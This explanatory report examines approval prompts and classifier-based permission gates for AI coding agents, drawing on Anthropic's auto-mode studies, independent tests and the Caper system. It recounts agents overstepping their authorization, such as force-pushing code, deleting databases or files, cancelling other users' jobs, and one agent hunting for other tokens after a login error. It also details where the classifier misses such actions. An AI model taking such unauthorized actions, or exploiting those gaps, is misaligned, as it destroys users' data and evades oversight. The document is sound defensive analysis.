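| Classifier | A few seconds | A small charge per check | Misjudging what the user authorized, possibly in the same way for every customer |

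Rules work best for a short list of actions that should never happen, but they do badly when a command looks harmless. Wu and colleagues tested a rule-based checker, which passes doubtful cases to a model, on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Files were harmed in 69.6% of the tasks with the checker and 71.6% with no check.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt stop reading it.

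A high approval rate doesn't prove that. If one call in 500 is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests, which is stronger evidence, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the August report. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

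Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so part of the drop could be because careless testers clicked faster and so saw more prompts.

Human reviewers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

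The test probably exaggerates the difference between people and the classifier. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, and the dangerous commands were obvious. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

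People did much better in Yan's study. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. The study measured whether people blocked actions outside the task, whether or not those actions were dangerous. Most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which they may have found helpful, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

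Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In its August report, Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Without a classifier, those users would realistically have no check on the agent's actions.

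### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the owner's fixed rules, which can still block an action or require a person's approval. It then allows read-only actions and routine edits to project files, and sends most other actions to the classifier.

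The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action. It also removes most tool results, because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. So if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

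By default, the classifier blocks production releases, mass deletion in cloud storage, and deletion of databases and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It should also block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other tokens, as the PocketOS agent did in Cursor.

To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier also enforces limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check, so these limits, unlike fixed rules, can disappear when the software compresses a long session, as seems to have happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

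After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user before the next action. In March, it ended the run at that point if no user was present. It now keeps refusing the action but lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent that repeatedly proposes dangerous actions continue unsupervised.

### The March error rates

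The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons about the calls the first flagged and clears most of them.

| Stage | Ordinary calls blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts the wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also releases some calls that the first stage was right to flag. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The 52 examples came from real sessions at Anthropic in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

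In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

OpenAI's auto-review for Codex does a similar job. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it refused 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test.

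### Why an independent test found 81%

When Anthropic launched the feature, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete code branches. An answer key for each request listed the items the agent could change, and the test system also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone.

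The agent attempted 253 changes. A language model compared each one with the key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Of the 142 unsafe changes, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

The 81% includes changes that the classifier never reviewed, which explains some of the gap between it and Anthropic's 17%. Claude Code allowed 93 of the 253 changes without sending them to the classifier, and 51 of those were unsafe. Of the 91 unsafe changes that the classifier reviewed, it allowed 64, or 70%.

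The choice of cases matters more. Anthropic collected actions that someone had thought were wrong during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side. Ji and colleagues point out that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The two tests also define "unsafe" differently. Ji and colleagues count a change as unsafe if it affects any item outside the permitted set, however minor the damage. In the broadest version of one task, the request drops the word "my" and refers to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, but the answer key still permits cancelling only the user's own jobs. An agent that cancels a colleague's stale job is therefore scored as unsafe for breaking a rule the user never stated.

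Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that this was the main difficulty. In November, they ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. Of the 143 changes the three agents attempted outside the permitted set, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. This finding is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' description of the key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request.

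| Test | What counted as harmful | Harmful actions | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Somebody at the company objected to it | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | A clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | Any item outside the answer key | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed changes only | The same | 91 | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | The same | 24 | 54% |
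| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | The same | 35 | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | The same | 84 | 93% |

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests, such as a rule that the agent could delete only files belonging to one person and one project. On the same recorded actions, the checkers allowed between 8% and 26% of harmful changes, compared with between 67% and 92% before. Each checker also blocked fewer legitimate changes. Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code.

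The clearer requests helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules included in the requests, none of them attempted a forbidden change in 384 runs. The rules came from the answer key and were therefore complete, which an owner's instructions rarely are. Still, writing down whose files an agent may delete takes little effort and seems to prevent many mistakes.

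When a user says "cancel the stale jobs", the best response may be to ask whose jobs they mean. Auto mode's classifier can only allow or block an action. Claude can ask the user, but according to the documentation, auto mode nudges it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

### Ten thousand calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are harmful, and every call goes through the gate. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's August study.

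| Gate | Harmful calls stopped | Harmful calls that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at the average rate of 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Person after 50 prompts, at 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Classifier, at 89% | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Both, where either can refuse | 17.9 | 2.1 |

The second row is probably more realistic for a person, who would pass the fiftieth prompt almost immediately. At eight seconds each, 10,000 prompts would also take about 22 hours.

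The August report doesn't give a rate of wrongly blocked calls. At the March rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block about 40 harmless calls, so only about 18 of its 58 refusals would be correct. That would be a serious problem if each refusal suspended an account, but here the agent usually only has to try once more after a wrong refusal.

About two of the 20 harmful calls would still get through. If one of them deleted the only copy of a database, stopping the other 18 would not undo the loss. If the 20 calls resembled those in the April stress test, about 16 would get through.

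### How to spend human attention

A prompt is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the interruption. Let p be the chance that the call is harmful, s the share of harmful calls the reviewer stops, H the loss from a harmful call and c the cost of asking. The condition is then

p × s × H > c

Suppose each approval prompt costs $1 of an engineer's time. If one database deletion in 100 is a mistake that would cost $20,000, a reviewer who stops 17% of mistakes saves an average of $34 per prompt. For a routine command that does $100 of damage once in 100,000 runs, the same reviewer saves about 0.02 cents per prompt. Unnecessary prompts also make the important ones less effective. If they tire the reviewer enough that only 5% of mistakes are stopped, the database prompt saves an average of only $10.

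*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, the reviewer reads every request when there are only five, but by the three-hundredth is likely to approve a harmful one. These results are calculated, not observed in people, but they fit the fall in attention that Anthropic measured.

A classifier can greatly reduce the number of approval prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With three requests to review instead of 720, a person can spend more time on each.

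If people review only the actions a classifier flags, they never see the mistakes it misses. Owners therefore need a rule that sends certain actions to a person regardless of the classifier's output. The obvious candidates are large payments, changes to production systems and any action rated hard to reverse.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yan used a model to filter out eight of the 18 prompts for a second group, but none of the prompts about the seven overreaching actions. This group blocked 53.9% of those actions, slightly fewer than the group that saw all 18 prompts. People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance and received about 11 prompts each, but they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

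Many approval prompts show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. An approver model then reads a short report of these effects. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

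Wu and colleagues tested Caper on the 102 tasks with hidden harm and on 102 harmless twins with the same request and command but a safe tool. Without the report, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The approver was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the report would help people, but a person can't judge a hidden effect from the command either.

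Caper can't undo effects outside its isolated copy, so it can't try out a request to delete a cloud volume. For such actions, the platform has to supply the preview. In the PocketOS case, a useful prompt would have replaced the volume's identifier with a warning that the volume held the live database and that the newest outside copy was three months old. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. Its participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

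*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, an approval prompt for publishing a project should mention that the agent has just copied a secret key into the project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing the whole plan before work starts as one alternative to approving each step. Plan review can catch a bad approach, but not a wrong identifier that the agent supplies later.

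### Who should approve high-stakes actions

Someone who has clicked through 200 prompts adds little protection, and naming that person as responsible mainly determines who is blamed. The August experiment might therefore seem to justify removing human approval altogether.

That is an argument against asking people to approve every action. A person who reviews three actions a day can call the colleague whose files the agent is about to delete, or may remember that a database labelled "test" has held live orders since last month. The classifier has no access to such facts unless someone has written them down, and the 132 unstated rules in Yang and colleagues' study suggest that people often don't.

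The companies that built these classifiers don't recommend relying on them alone. Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees". In its August report, Anthropic presents evidence against manual approval but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who already divide the work this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to refuse the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens,"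 the engineer said. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common these precautions are.

This kind of approval works only if the person has enough time to investigate and the authority to refuse. The classifier should check these calls too, because in the August study it blocked 800 commands that people had approved. A company can allow a deletion only if the person approves it and the classifier doesn't block it. For the most damaging changes, it can also require a second person's approval, as Amazon did for production access after the Kiro outage.
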